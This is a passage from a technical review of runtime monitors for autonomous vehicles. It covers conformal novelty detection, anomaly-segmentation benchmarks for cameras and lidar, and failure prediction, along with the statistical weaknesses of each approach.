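Suppose the calibration set has 99 images and 2 of them have scores at least as extreme as the new image's. Then p = (2 + 1) / (99 + 1) = 0.03. If the new image comes from the same source as the calibration images, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it lands among the three most extreme only 3% of the time. A monitor that raises an alarm whenever p is 0.05 or less therefore has a false alarm rate of at most 5%. A poor scoring method catches fewer unfamiliar scenes, but the 5% limit still holds.

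The "+1" in both the numerator and denominator counts the new image. Cai and Koutsoukos leave both out, which would give 2/99, or 0.020. The difference matters most when a new score is higher than every calibration score. Their formula then gives a p-value of 0, whereas the formula with "+1" gives 0.01, the lowest value that 99 calibration images can support. To set a false alarm rate of 0.1% per image, an engineer needs at least 999 calibration images.

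The guarantee depends on exchangeability, the assumption that the calibration images and the new image were equally likely to arrive in any order, like cards from a well-shuffled deck. Consecutive video frames are not exchangeable because each frame is nearly a copy of the one before. If a car passes an unusual mural and one frame has a p-value of 0.03, the next twenty will probably have similar values. The false alarm rate may still average 5% over many drives, but one drive could have none and another could have hundreds in a row.

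Cai and Koutsoukos shuffle the recorded images before dividing them into training and calibration sets. This makes the stored data exchangeable, but not the images a car meets on the road, which still arrive in sequence. Shuffling may also make the calibration scores too low. In one of their tests, they randomly divided 4,445 images from a single drive, taken seven times a second, into 3,556 for training and 889 for calibration. Almost every calibration image therefore had a neighbour in the training set taken a seventh of a second earlier or later. Ordinary images from a new drive have no such near-copies in the training set, so they could score higher than the calibration images and set off too many alarms.

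### Combining p-values over time

A small p-value in one frame is weak evidence that a scene is unfamiliar, so monitors combine several p-values. Cai and Koutsoukos use a martingale, a running product that grows only when small p-values accumulate. Each p-value contributes the factor s × p^(s − 1), where s is a number between 0 and 1. With s = 0.5, a p-value of 0.03 gives a factor of about 2.9, and a p-value of 0.5 gives about 0.7. After ten frames, the product is about 40,000 if every p-value is 0.03 and about 0.03 if every p-value is 0.5. To avoid choosing s, they average the product over all values of s from 0 to 1.

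The product counts every frame as new evidence. In a familiar scene, the chance of a product of 40,000 or more would be at most 1 in 40,000 if the ten p-values were independent. If the ten frames were almost identical and shared one p-value, the chance would be 3%, because one unusual frame would be enough. Cai and Koutsoukos offer partial remedies. With the VAE, they make several randomly varied copies of the current frame and compute a p-value for each. With SVDD, they use a sliding window of at least ten frames, because the correlation between scores in their braking test fell below 0.1 after about nine. They acknowledge that neither method gives independent p-values, so the formal guarantee does not cover their final alarm.

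The VAE version adds a cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which ignores brief peaks. The sum starts at zero and never goes below it. At every frame, it adds the logarithm of the martingale and subtracts a fixed allowance. Suppose the logarithm is 2 in ordinary driving and 12 in an unfamiliar scene, the allowance is 6 and the alarm threshold is 50. In ordinary driving the sum stays at zero. In the unfamiliar scene it rises by 6 per frame and crosses the threshold at the ninth frame, which takes 0.45 seconds at 20 frames a second. A higher threshold would suppress more false alarms but shorten the lead time.

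The memory-based detector handles correlated frames by combining their p-values through the harmonic mean, which is the number of p-values divided by the sum of their reciprocals. Ten frames with p-values of 0.03 have a harmonic mean of 0.03, so repeated frames do not inflate the evidence. The detector compares the result with a critical value calculated from the engineer's chosen false alarm rate. This keeps the probability of an alarm in a window of familiar frames below the chosen rate, even if the frames depend on one another.

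This guarantee assumes that every p-value is valid, so the calibration images must come from the same source as the frames on the road. In the detector's tests, the false alarm rate stayed within the limit on average over ten random divisions of the data, which is weaker than staying within it on every drive. The limit also applies to each window rather than to a whole drive. If a drive contains 400 windows and each has up to a 0.05% chance of a false alarm, up to 20% of such drives may have at least one false alarm.

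### Tests in braking, steering and real traffic

In the emergency-braking test, one network estimated the distance to a stopped car from camera images and another controlled the brakes. The simulated car started about 100 metres away at 90 to 100 km/h and was supposed to stop one to three metres short. Cai and Koutsoukos had trained the distance network on light rain, up to 20 on the simulator's scale of 0 to 100. The rain grew heavier than that in 92 of 200 test runs, which affected the images but not the grip of the tyres. In one of those 92 runs, the distance estimate was wrong by almost 9 metres, compared with about half a metre in normal tests, and the car hit the one in front.

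The monitors raised an alarm in all 92 runs with heavier rain and a false alarm in at most 2 of the other 108. On average, the alarm came 12 to 24 frames (0.6 to 1.2 seconds) after the rain passed 20, and a car at the starting speed covers roughly 16 to 32 metres in that time. The researchers had searched for settings that kept the average delay below 25 frames and produced fewer than two false alarms. They apparently used the same 200 runs for this search, so the monitors would probably do somewhat worse on new runs.

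The steering test used two black lines painted on the road at a simulated right turn to mislead a network that steers directly from camera images. Across 105 drives with the lines in different positions, the monitors detected the attack every time, and the car crashed in 69. The alarms were all correct as a test of unfamiliarity, since no training image had such lines, but as predictions of failure they were wrong in the 36 drives that ended without a crash. Detection was also easier because Cai and Koutsoukos had trained the monitors on only 506 images of one simulated environment, a narrow sample of normal scenes.

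Their third test used real recordings from Ford test vehicles. A network trained on a single drive in cloudy weather, over freeways, overpasses and bridges, estimated changes in the car's heading. The unfamiliar recordings showed residential streets in sunshine. On 50 familiar and 50 unfamiliar clips, each 20 seconds long, the monitors gave no false alarms and missed at most one unfamiliar clip. They took about 1.4 to 2.3 seconds on average to raise an alarm. The task was easy because the two kinds of clips differed in weather, light and type of road at once. A robotaxi that called a remote agent whenever it entered a sunny residential street would be of little use, since the alarms would only show that its training set was too small.

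The memory-based detector did equally well in the braking simulation, flagging all 74 runs with heavy rain and raising no false alarms in 26 normal ones. It did worse at warning of crashes in advance. A small racing car steered by laser scans sometimes crashed when reflective walls distorted the scans, a distortion missing from its simulated training data. At its best setting, the detector warned of about 75% of the 55 crashes, with a false alarm rate of around 18%.

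### Harmless changes and small dangers

The main weakness of all these scores is that they measure how much an image has changed, which is a poor guide to danger. With the gamma fit described above, the average reconstruction error is 0.038 and the 5% threshold is 0.056. Suppose a camera image has 200 by 66 pixels, or 13,200, and a child covers 100 of them. Even if the autoencoder reconstructs the child very badly, with a squared error of 0.5 on each of those pixels, the image's average error rises only to about 0.042 and no alarm sounds. If dusk raises the error on every pixel by just 0.02, the average reaches 0.058 and the alarm sounds, although the road is clear. The child would have to fill about 500 pixels to trigger the alarm, and by then the car would be much closer.

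A scene can be unfamiliar without being dangerous. In one normal braking run, the VAE could not reproduce a speed limit sign properly. The p-values dropped as the car approached the sign and recovered once the car had passed it, though the sign had no bearing on the distance to the car ahead. In SelfOracle's tests, harmless stretches of bad weather caused most of the false alarms.

Cai and Koutsoukos try to reduce these false alarms with saliency maps, which estimate how strongly each part of the image influenced the network's output. Weighting the reconstruction error by the map reduces the effect of the speed limit sign. In the braking test, it also delayed the average alarm by roughly four frames, because the monitor now responded only once the rain affected the parts of the image that the network used. The weighting may also make the monitor more likely to miss real hazards. If the driving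 network fails to detect a child, the child's pixels have little influence on its output, so the saliency map gives them little weight and the monitor becomes less sensitive to them.

A correct alarm about fog or darkness is not always a good reason to call a remote human, who sees the same murky image. If the fog is thick enough to put the vehicle outside its operational design domain, the vehicle needs to reach a minimal risk condition whatever the human advises. A novelty score for the whole image is better suited to triggering that response than to requesting advice about a particular object, because it doesn't identify what the human should look at.

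Newer work often adds other detectors to cover what the whole-image score misses. *An Expert Ensemble for Detecting Anomalous Scenes, Interactions, and Behaviors* (2025) combines a scene detector, which raises an alarm when the overall appearance is unfamiliar, with separate detectors for interactions between road users and for unusual behaviour. It also explains that standard methods for finding odd events in video work poorly on cars because they assume a fixed camera, as in surveillance, and struggle when the camera moves fast. In *AD4AD*, Genilotti, Stropeni and colleagues (2026) score each pixel separately, so a small obstacle can stand out even if it barely shifts the whole-image average.

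### Foundation-model features and later successors

SelfOracle's autoencoder was trained only on a few simulated tracks. *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving* (Keser, Orhan and colleagues, 2025) instead uses features from vision foundation models, large networks that other researchers have trained on very varied images. This training makes them better at representing what a scene contains. The monitor uses such a model to convert each camera image into a list of numbers (the feature vector), which it compares with the vectors of the images used to train the perception software.

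The simplest comparison uses cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. The monitor can average the similarity over all the training images or, to save time, compute only the similarity to their mean vector. Comparing with the mean can give wrong results when the training data contain several kinds of scene. Suppose that day images have the vector (1, 0), night images have (0, 1), and there are equally many of each. The mean is (0.5, 0.5). A new image with the vector (0.7, 0.7) resembles neither kind closely, yet the monitor would rate it as more normal than the day and night images, because its similarity to the mean is 1 and theirs is only 0.71.

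Density models avoid this error. A Gaussian mixture model describes the training vectors as several bell-shaped clouds. In the example, it could place one cloud over the day images and another over the night images, and give the gap between them a low probability. A normalizing flow learns a reversible transformation that turns the training vectors into a single standard bell shape, in which the probability of any new vector is easy to calculate. Keser and colleagues also tested a one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around the training vectors.

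The study compared four foundation models and these five ways of scoring on twelve real and synthetic datasets. Street scenes from the Cityscapes dataset served as the normal images. The unfamiliar images included foggy versions of those scenes, real photographs of debris and other hazards on the road, and street scenes into which a generative model had inserted odd objects. The foundation-model monitors detected both new objects and changes in weather and light better than the existing methods they were compared with. This test was broader than the one with rain on a simulated track.

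Keser and colleagues also tested whether their score was related to mistakes. They used it to discard unfamiliar images before a perception network labelled the rest pixel by pixel. The network's accuracy improved as they discarded more, so unfamiliar images were harder for it on average. But a moving vehicle can't discard an image and wait for an easier one, and average accuracy doesn't show how many of the discarded images would have caused dangerous errors.

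Other successors focus on the timing of the alarm. *Adaptive Multi-Mode Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) monitors the errors a vehicle makes when it forecasts where other road users will go. It treats entering an unfamiliar situation as a change point, an unknown moment at which the errors start to follow a different distribution. It aims to keep the worst-case average delay after that moment short while controlling the mean time between false alarms. If both distributions are known, the CUSUM procedure gives the shortest possible delay for a given false alarm rate. In practice, engineers can often estimate the ordinary distribution from recorded driving, but they have much less information about situations they have not yet met. The forecast errors measure actual mistakes, but the error of a three-second forecast is only fully known three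 seconds later.

Methods from outside driving address the exchangeability problem by giving calibration scores unequal weights. *Adaptive Conformal Anomaly Detection with Time Series Foundation Models for Signal Monitoring* (2026) describes earlier methods in which a score's weight shrinks steadily with age. If each step reduced the weight by 1%, a score from 100 steps ago would count about 37% as much as a new one. The paper proposes learning the weights instead, and claims a guaranteed false alarm rate even without exchangeability. In a vehicle, such adaptation could stop a monitor from raising alarms all evening because the sun has set, but it might also lead the monitor to treat slowly thickening fog as normal.

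The case for monitoring a network's internal features has also weakened. In *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026) trained monitors to recognise frames on which a driving network would make large errors. They tested LaneSegNet, which maps the lanes while the car drives, and VAD, an end-to-end planner. For LaneSegNet, a monitor using internal features reached an AUROC of 0.780, compared with 0.825 for one using only the network's final output. For VAD, a monitor using internal features reached 0.868, compared with 0.924 for one using the car's own motion, the driving command and the planned path. Adding internal features to either of the simpler monitors brought no statistically clear improvement.

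These monitors learned from labelled errors, as does the collision predictor in *EvoEye* (Cheng, Briand and Xie, 2026), so they are failure predictors, not novelty detectors. The audit doesn't rule out using feature distance to spot unfamiliar scenes, but it suggests that to predict errors, engineers should first try the vehicle's speed and planned path. These take almost no computation to read and are better indicators of what the car is about to do than the scene's appearance.

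## Detecting unknown objects and unusual behaviour on the road

Some detectors score each pixel, lidar point or nearby road user for how unusual it is, instead of scoring the whole image. A car using one could mark the odd thing on the picture it sends with a request for help. Most of this research concerns objects lying on the road. *Spotting the Unexpected (STU)* (Nekrasov, Burdorf et al., 2025) cites figures from the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, an American charity, which reported that debris contributed to more than 50,000 crashes and 125 deaths a year between 2011 and 2014.

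### Scores for each pixel

A segmentation network gives each pixel of a camera image a label from a fixed list, such as road, car or sky. Most of these networks learned the 19 classes of Cityscapes, a collection of European street photographs. An object outside the list still gets one of its labels. *The Fishyscapes Benchmark* (Blum, Sarlin and colleagues, 2019) shows a network that labels a tiger as a person with high confidence.

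The simplest score for a pixel is one minus its highest class probability. This score has the same weakness that led to a horse-drawn carriage being mistaken for a car. Newer networks partly avoid this problem by predicting masks, which are maps of the image with a value between 0 and 1 at every pixel. Each mask has its own class probabilities. To get a pixel's probability of "road", the network multiplies each mask's value at that pixel by the mask's probability of "road" and adds up the products. The masks don't have to cover every pixel, so all the class probabilities at a pixel can be low.

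For example, a mask might have a 0.95 probability of being road. On plain asphalt, the mask's value is 0.99, so a pixel's road probability is about 0.94 and its anomaly score is 0.06. On a tyre lying in the lane, the mask's value may drop to 0.2, which gives a road probability of 0.19. If no other class has a higher probability, the anomaly score is 0.81. But if the mask's value stays high on the tyre, the score stays near zero and the detector misses it.

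*LARAD* (Mu, Chen and Xu, 2026) starts from this score and passes the suspicious regions to a small extra branch of the network, which outlines the objects. Like many recent detectors, it also trains on stand-ins for unknown objects, which are usually cut out of a general photo collection and pasted into street scenes. Mu and colleagues object that a network trained this way may learn to spot foreign textures instead of obstacles, so they added more than 6,000 images in which they had moved background objects from Cityscapes photographs onto the road. In these images the texture matches and only the position is wrong.

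### How researchers built the road benchmarks

To compare detectors, researchers need images in which they know exactly which pixels belong to an unusual object. They either paste such objects into existing images or photograph real ones.

| Benchmark | Test material | Odd objects | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fishyscapes Static (2019) | 1,000 images | 12 classes, such as cows, boats and sofas | Pasted into Cityscapes photographs, some with artificial fog |
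| Fishyscapes Lost & Found (2019) | 275 images | Mostly very small road hazards | Real photographs, staged |
| RoadAnomaly21 (2021) | 100 images | 26 types, such as animals and unknown vehicles | Real photographs from the web |
| RoadObstacle21 (2021) | 327 images | 31 types, such as stuffed toys, sleighs and tree stumps | Real photographs, staged |
| STU (2025) | 51 lidar sequences with 8,022 scans | Buckets, chairs, surfboards and others | Real recordings, nearly all staged |

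*SegmentMeIfYouCan* (Chan, Lis and colleagues, 2021) introduced two datasets, RoadAnomaly21 and RoadObstacle21. In RoadAnomaly21, an anomaly is any object that fits none of the Cityscapes classes, wherever it appears in the image. In RoadObstacle21, an obstacle is anything on the road that a car cannot drive over, and the area outside the road is ignored. SegmentMeIfYouCan, Fishyscapes and STU all keep their test labels secret, which makes it harder for developers to tune a detector to the test.

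### Average precision and false alarms at 95% detection

Obstacles cover only 0.12% of the pixels in RoadObstacle21. Because odd pixels are so rare, the benchmarks rank detectors by average precision (AP), an estimate of the area under the precision-recall curve, rather than by AUROC. To calculate AP, researchers sort all pixels from the highest score to the lowest, note the precision so far at each pixel that really is odd, and take the mean of these values. If the sorted list runs odd, normal, odd, normal, normal, the precision is 1/1 at the first odd pixel and 2/3 at the second, so the AP is 83%. Random scores give an AP equal to the share of odd pixels, which is 0.3% for Fishyscapes Lost & Found.

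The benchmarks also report FPR95, here the share of normal pixels that a detector flags when its threshold is set to catch 95% of the anomalous pixels in the test set.

The next table shows the launch result with the highest AP next to the highest AP in two comparisons from 2026. The 2026 camera figures come from Mu and colleagues, and the lidar figures from Li, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Distribution Prior for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection*.

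| Benchmark | AP at launch | FPR95 at launch | AP in 2026 | FPR95 in 2026 | Detector in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fishyscapes Static | 62.1% | 17.4% | 98.0% | 0.04% | LARAD |
| Fishyscapes Lost & Found | 34.3% | 47.4% | 93.6% | 0.54% | PixOOD |
| RoadAnomaly21 | 85.5% | 15.0% | 96.6% | 2.5% | LARAD |
| RoadObstacle21 | 85.1% | 0.8% | 95.3% | 0.07% | MultiShiftSeg |
| STU | 5.2% | 58.1% | 61.3% | 3.3% | Neural Distribution Prior |

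The progress is large, but the results in the two Fishyscapes rows are less directly comparable than they appear. Mu and colleagues list Fishyscapes among the benchmarks with public labels, so their figures probably come from its small public validation sets, whereas Blum and colleagues used the hidden test images.

Results on pasted objects also deserve less weight than results on real ones, because a detector can learn to recognise the pasting. Blum and colleagues ran a third test with objects cropped from web pictures, which they planned to renew every three months. In the June 2019 version they blended the objects in more carefully than in March, for example by adding motion blur, and the average precision of the detector that had led in March fell from 78.9% to 41.9%. The same detector reached 4.3% on the real photographs of Lost & Found.

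### Why pixel rates say little about requests

The same pixel-level false alarm rate can lead to very different numbers of requests for help. If a network scores the whole frame of a two-megapixel camera, a 1% rate means an average of 20,000 false pixels per frame. The obstacles in RoadObstacle21 cover about 0.1% of the image on average, or roughly 2,000 pixels at that resolution. The false pixels could therefore form ten obstacle-sized patches in every frame, and the vehicle would always have a reason to ask for help. They could also form a thin line along the kerb, which a simple filter would remove, or all come from one frame in a hundred that the network misread from edge to edge.

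Chan and colleagues therefore also count connected regions. In the most lenient version of their count, a detector finds an obstacle if the overlap between the obstacle and the flagged area exceeds 25% of their combined area. A flagged region is false if no more than 25% of it lies on real obstacles. By this count, the best detector at launch missed 136 of the 388 obstacles and produced 151 false regions in 327 images, despite an FPR95 of only 0.8%. The plain softmax score missed 255 obstacles and produced 1,494 false regions, about 4.6 per image.

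Both counts make the detectors look better than they are, because Chan and colleagues chose each threshold using pixel results from the same images they tested on, and discarded flagged regions smaller than 50 pixels. Even if the vehicle merged repeated sightings of the same false region, one for every two images would be far more than a control room could handle.

Region results have improved more slowly than pixel results. *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (2026) reports an F1 score of 69.8% on RoadObstacle21 for an earlier detector, Mask2Anomaly, compared with 54.2% for the best detector when the benchmark launched. The F1 score is 2 × hits / (2 × hits + misses + false regions), so 7 hits, 3 misses and 3 false regions give 70%. Mask2Anomaly therefore still made roughly six mistakes for every seven hits, although its pixel-level FPR95 is 0.2%. The paper's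 own detector does slightly better.

A region can contain more than one object, since two boxes that touch form one region. *SAFe* (2026) uses a newer benchmark, OoDIS, which adds labels for individual objects to the images of Lost & Found and SegmentMeIfYouCan.

### Odd objects in lidar scans

Lidar measures distances with its own laser pulses, so it also works in the dark, and it returns a cloud of points. For the STU dataset, Nekrasov and colleagues mounted a 128-beam lidar and eight cameras on a car and recorded 70 sequences with odd objects. Two show objects they came across on public roads, such as a bucket on a highway. They staged the other 68 on quiet streets, where two spotters watched for traffic, a third person put the object on the road, and a driver passed it at no more than 50 km/h.

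Only a few dozen of the roughly 100,000 points in a scan belong to the object. The networks tested at the benchmark's launch often gave those points a familiar label with high confidence, and one labelled a chair on the road as a vehicle. Deep ensembles, which were good at predicting when a simulated car would leave its track, had the highest average precision of the five methods tested at launch, at only 5.2%.

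Roads and buildings supply most of the points in the training data, which makes the network's confidence uneven across classes. To correct for this, Li and colleagues multiply each point's score by a learned weight that depends on how the point's class scores compare with the patterns typical of training. They also create artificial anomalies for training by raising random patches of road into smooth bumps. The full method reached an AP of 74.2% on the validation scans, compared with 2.1% for a version whose only training anomalies were unlabelled objects in the training data, such as rubbish bins and lamps.

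On the hidden test scans, the full method had an AP of 61.3% but found only 26% of the objects, where an object counts as found if the overlap between the prediction and the label exceeds 50%. The published scores include both the detection rate and a measure that penalises false objects, so they can also be used to estimate the number of false objects. The table gives the results per 100 labelled objects.

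| Detector | Found | Missed | False objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest raw class score (2025) | 26 | 74 | about 2,300 |
| Deep ensemble (2025) | 17 | 83 | about 200 |
| Neural Distribution Prior (2026) | 26 | 74 | about 38 |

The newer detector found no more objects than the simplest launch method, but it produced only about one-sixtieth as many false detections. That is a real advance for a vehicle that has to decide when to call a human. Large, close objects dominate the pixel and point measures, which hides the missed objects. A chair a few metres away may return hundreds of points, while a distant bucket may return only five.

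STU's object counts may be too harsh for this purpose. If a detector flags only a third of a surfboard, STU counts both a missed object and a false detection, but a remote agent who saw that third highlighted would probably recognise the board. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their outlines are sometimes inaccurate.

Cameras can help reduce the false alarms. *ReinSeg* (Zhang, Wang and Zuo, 2026) uses camera images to adjust the lidar network's features, but caps each adjustment at 10% of the feature's size so that a dirty or missing camera cannot override the lidar. With the threshold set to detect 95% of the points on odd objects, this cut the number of normal points wrongly flagged across the 1,960 validation scans from 67.5 million to 20.6 million. That is still about 10,500 false points per scan, while odd objects average only 45 points per scan. Li and colleagues' lidar-only method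 did better on the same scans, wrongly flagging 1.43% of normal points at the same detection rate, which would be about 1,400 per scan.

### Monitoring an object detector's activations

Engineers can also detect unfamiliar input by monitoring activations in the object detector that the vehicle already uses. In *Runtime Monitoring for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Object Detection Neural Networks*, Hashemi, Křetínský and colleagues (2022) ran 500 Cityscapes training images through a detector and recorded the activation (output) of every unit in one of its last layers. They set each unit's normal range at about two standard deviations either side of its mean activation. The monitor scores a new image by the share of units outside their normal range. The researchers set the threshold from the scores of 100 calibration images, using the conformal method already described for novelty scores.

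With the threshold at 5%, the monitor flagged 3 or 6 of 100 new Cityscapes images, depending on which layer it read. It also flagged all 100 images from each of two other driving datasets, KITTI and A2D2. These alarms count as correct in the study, but the KITTI images show ordinary driving in a German city, so an operator would regard the KITTI alarms as false. The monitor had probably reacted to a different camera or different image processing.

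The monitor was less sensitive to slight random noise, which was barely visible to a person but greatly reduced the number of objects the detector found. It flagged only 7 to 9 of 100 images with this noise, but more than 90 of 100 when the noise was stronger.

This monitor scores the whole image, even though it uses values from inside an object detector. Hashemi and colleagues considered separate ranges for each class but rejected them. A pedestrian affects only a few units, and which ones depends on where the pedestrian stands, so the ranges for "pedestrian" would mostly describe the background. To identify an unfamiliar object, a monitor would have to check the units for each detected box separately, and it would still miss any object the detector didn't box.

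### Unusual movement by other road users

A car can look familiar and still be dangerous because of how it moves. *An Expert Ensemble for Detecting Anomalous Scenes, Interactions, and Behaviors* combines a detector that scores the novelty of the whole image with two that analyse movement in video from a single forward camera.

The behaviour detector forecasts where each road user will appear in the next frames. It makes a new forecast at every frame, so it has several forecasts for any given moment, and it scores how much they disagree. If a cyclist is riding predictably, forecasts made one second and half a second ago put the cyclist near the same spot. If the cyclist swerved between the two forecasts, they lie far apart and the score rises. The network trains only on normal traffic, so it needs no examples of accidents.

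A detector that looks for errors in movement forecasts can miss two cars touching at low speed, because each may move so smoothly that every forecast is right. The interaction detector therefore models the relative movement of pairs of road users and reacts when two of them approach each other in an unusual way. Neither detector helps if the camera software has detected no other road user, for example when the vehicle itself slides towards a guardrail. The scene detector covers that case, but it tends to miss collisions far ahead because they change only a few pixels.

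The three scores are noisy, so the system combines them with a Kalman filter, which keeps a running estimate and moves it part of the way towards each new reading. If the estimate is 0.2, the new reading is 0.8 and the filter moves a quarter of the way, the estimate becomes 0.35. With an alarm threshold of 0.5, a single bad frame like this would not trigger an alarm, but a real event with readings of 0.8 would have to last three frames to trigger one.

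The researchers report better detection than earlier methods on a large set of real traffic videos. Unlike earlier tests, theirs did not rescale each video's scores so that the lowest became 0 and the highest 1. A vehicle cannot rescale this way, because it doesn't know its highest score until the drive is over. Rescaling also guarantees a high peak in every accident video, however weakly the detector reacted.

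Most of these alarms would come too late for a remote agent to prevent anything, since a swerve or a collision is over in a second or two. They could still trigger a useful request for help after the vehicle has stopped, for example when two crashed cars block the road and the planner needs a way round them.

### How far the benchmarks resemble rare scenes on the road

A detector that leads one benchmark can do badly on another. When set to catch 95% of anomalous pixels, LARAD wrongly flags 0.07% of normal pixels on RoadObstacle21 but 11.6% on Fishyscapes Lost & Found, although both benchmarks consist of staged objects on real roads. Part of the gap in this measure, called FPR95, may come from the scoring, since RoadObstacle21 counts only pixels on the road. Mu and colleagues attribute the gap to their detector's reliance on the layout of the scene, which makes it less sensitive to very small,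 isolated objects. PixOOD, which leads on Lost & Found, has an FPR95 of 54.3% on RoadAnomaly21.

Maskomaly, which needs no training on odd objects, also performs very differently across datasets. Its AP on RoadAnomaly21 is 93.4%. *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports beating it by 50 points on Lost & Found with an AP below 75%, so Maskomaly's AP there is below 25%. A fleet that moves into a new city faces a similar change in data, and nobody will have labelled the new streets to measure how much worse the detector has become.

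The datasets also cover a narrow range of conditions. Chan and colleagues list snow and night among the conditions in RoadObstacle21, but the survey *Perception Datasets for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2023) describes its images as taken by day in clear weather. Chan and colleagues collected 85 further images at night and in extreme weather, such as snowstorms, but left them out of their experiments because they differed too much from the rest. The 51 test sequences of STU come from only six streets. Its test objects were also chosen because they appear nowhere in the training data. This makes it clear which objects count as unknown, but it excludes partly familiar ones, such as a rubbish bin lying on its side.

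The camera benchmarks contain almost no roads without odd objects, which is a more serious problem for help requests. Every RoadAnomaly21 image has at least one odd object, and Blum and colleagues removed the Lost & Found pictures that had none. STU has two recordings without odd objects, but researchers use them for training and for checking the normal labels. So none of these results shows how many alarms per hour a system would raise on ordinary drives, which make up nearly all of a fleet's driving.

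The benchmarks use recordings, so an alarm never changes what the vehicle does next. STU scores detection only within 50 metres, because the main training data has no labels beyond that distance. A car braking gently from 35 mph needs about 41 metres to stop, so it could stop before reaching an object detected at 50 metres if it reacted within about half a second. A truck at 65 mph would need about 140 metres.

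Chan and colleagues warn that their benchmark "cannot certify fitness for real-world deployment" and falls far short of covering every kind of anomaly. It also doesn't measure whether a vehicle needs to avoid an object. RoadObstacle21 counts a stuffed toy and a tree stump equally as obstacles, though a truck could drive over the toy but not the stump.

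## Predicting that the vehicle is about to fail

Some monitors try to estimate the chance of a crash or other failure instead of how unfamiliar the scene is. Their developers must define failure and collect examples or measurements of it, which are harder to obtain than recordings of ordinary driving.

### Why unfamiliar does not mean unsafe

*A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* (Sinha, Sharma et al., 2022) argues that engineers should judge an unfamiliar input by its effect on the whole robot. One example is a delivery drone whose image-recognition network misses objects absent from its training data. Missing a distant bird of an unknown breed probably won't make the drone crash, but missing a nearby tree may. A monitor that checks only for unfamiliar objects would treat the two cases alike.

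The effect of an error also depends on what the robot is doing. At high speed, a missed detection in a single image can make it impossible to avoid an obstacle. A slow drone that misses a tree in one image may get several more images of it before coming close.

A model can also fail on a kind of input that its training data includes, such as a rare European traffic sign that it may have seen too seldom to learn. If one street image in 100,000 shows a person lying on the road, a million training images contain about ten. Another such image would not be foreign to the data, but the network has had little chance to learn from so few examples. Sinha and colleagues therefore prefer to ask where a particular model is competent, and the answer depends on what the robot uses the model for.

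Some failures involve more than one component. *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2019) describes simulated tests of the driver-assistance software OpenPilot. The tests were designed to find failures, defined as moments when a collision was less than 0.1 seconds away. Some of these failures, particularly in direct sunlight, came from the interaction between perception and planning. Neither system failed badly by itself, so a monitor that checked only one could have missed the danger.

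### Learning where the software and a human driver differ

One way to predict failure is to train a second network on the driving software's past mistakes. Hecker, Dai and Van Gool (2018), in *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving*, did this with a network that chose a steering angle and a speed from camera images and the car's recent motion. They compared its choices with those of the human who had driven the recorded route. A moment counted as a failure if

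|human steering angle − network steering angle| ≥ Tₐ, or |human speed − network speed| ≥ Tₛ

A failure was defined as a difference between the human's and the network's steering angle or speed that exceeded a set limit. Three pairs of limits were tested: 5 degrees and 2 km/h, 7 degrees and 3 km/h, and 10 degrees and 5 km/h. For example, if the human steers at 12 degrees and the network at 4, with nearly the same speed, the 8-degree difference is a failure under the first two definitions but not the third. The second network had to predict whether any failure would occur within the next two seconds.

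Hecker and colleagues used about 150,000 sequences from a car in Switzerland. They trained the driving network on one third and the failure predictor on another, then tested both on the rest. The separation matters because a network makes unusually few errors on its own training data, and a predictor trained on those errors would predict too few failures. SelfOracle, by contrast, learned only from normal driving.

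In the test, a human driver took over in the scenes with the highest predicted risk, and the remaining failures were counted. The comparison method handed over control at regular intervals, regardless of the scene. With this method, a human who drives 10% of the time should prevent about 10% of the failures.

Hecker and colleagues express the benefit as a "safety gain" over regular handovers, which reaches 349.9% at the loosest definition of failure when the human drives 40% of the time. They don't define the gain. The numbers make sense if it compares how many failures remain. It cannot mean additional failures removed, because regular handovers already remove about 40% and no method can remove more than 100%. The following table converts the gains into the share of failures removed, assuming they compare remaining failures.

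| Share of time the human drives | Regular handovers | Predictor, limits 5° and 2 km/h | Predictor, limits 7° and 3 km/h | Predictor, limits 10° and 5 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 16% | 27% | 41% |
| 25% | 25% | 37% | 54% | 70% |
| 40% | 40% | 56% | 72% | 87% |

The predictor also did better than Monte Carlo dropout, which hands over when the driving network's output varies across repeated runs. The predictor did best when only large differences from the recorded steering and speed counted as failures. Hecker and colleagues suggest that small differences partly reflect noise in the recordings.

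Disagreement with one human driver is a weak definition of failure. If the human turns left and the network would have gone straight, both choices may be safe. The driving network failed especially often at intersections, partly because it was not given the route, so the predictor may have learned to recognise intersections as much as danger. The driving network also never controlled the car, so the test could not show whether its choices would have led to a collision.

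The method would give a remote human little time. Its two-second window includes the present moment, so a correct alarm may come with no lead time. Even with the full two seconds, a car at 35 mph travels 31 metres, which is less than it needs for a gentle stop. The test also assumes that the human drives during the risky stretch. If humans drove 10% of the time, a fleet of 100 cars would need about ten remote drivers at any moment. Most of the companies that answered Senator Markey rule out remote driving.

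An alarm of this kind also comes without a reason. Hecker and colleagues found it hard to tell why the predictor rated a scene as hazardous, and suggested adding a short explanation such as "road getting too narrow". A remote agent would need that explanation even more than a driver in the seat, because the agent has not watched the road before the alarm.

### Predicting takeovers seven seconds ahead

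Test drives provide another kind of label, the disengagement. Under the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) definition, reproduced in *Developing IncidentUI* (2023), a disengagement occurs when an automated vehicle switches out of autonomous mode because its technology has failed or because its test driver has to take control for safety. A monitor can learn what usually happens in the seconds before a disengagement.

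In *Introspective Black Box Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving*, Kuhn, Hofbauer and colleagues (2020) used three months of drives by BMW research vehicles to train a recurrent network, which processes a sequence step by step. The network learned to distinguish sensor data from up to ten seconds before a disengagement from data recorded during successful driving. Its inputs were the car's own motion data and the number of objects the car had detected. It needed no access to the driving software, so the method could in principle work on any vehicle. The network predicted disengagements up to seven seconds ahead with more than 80% accuracy.

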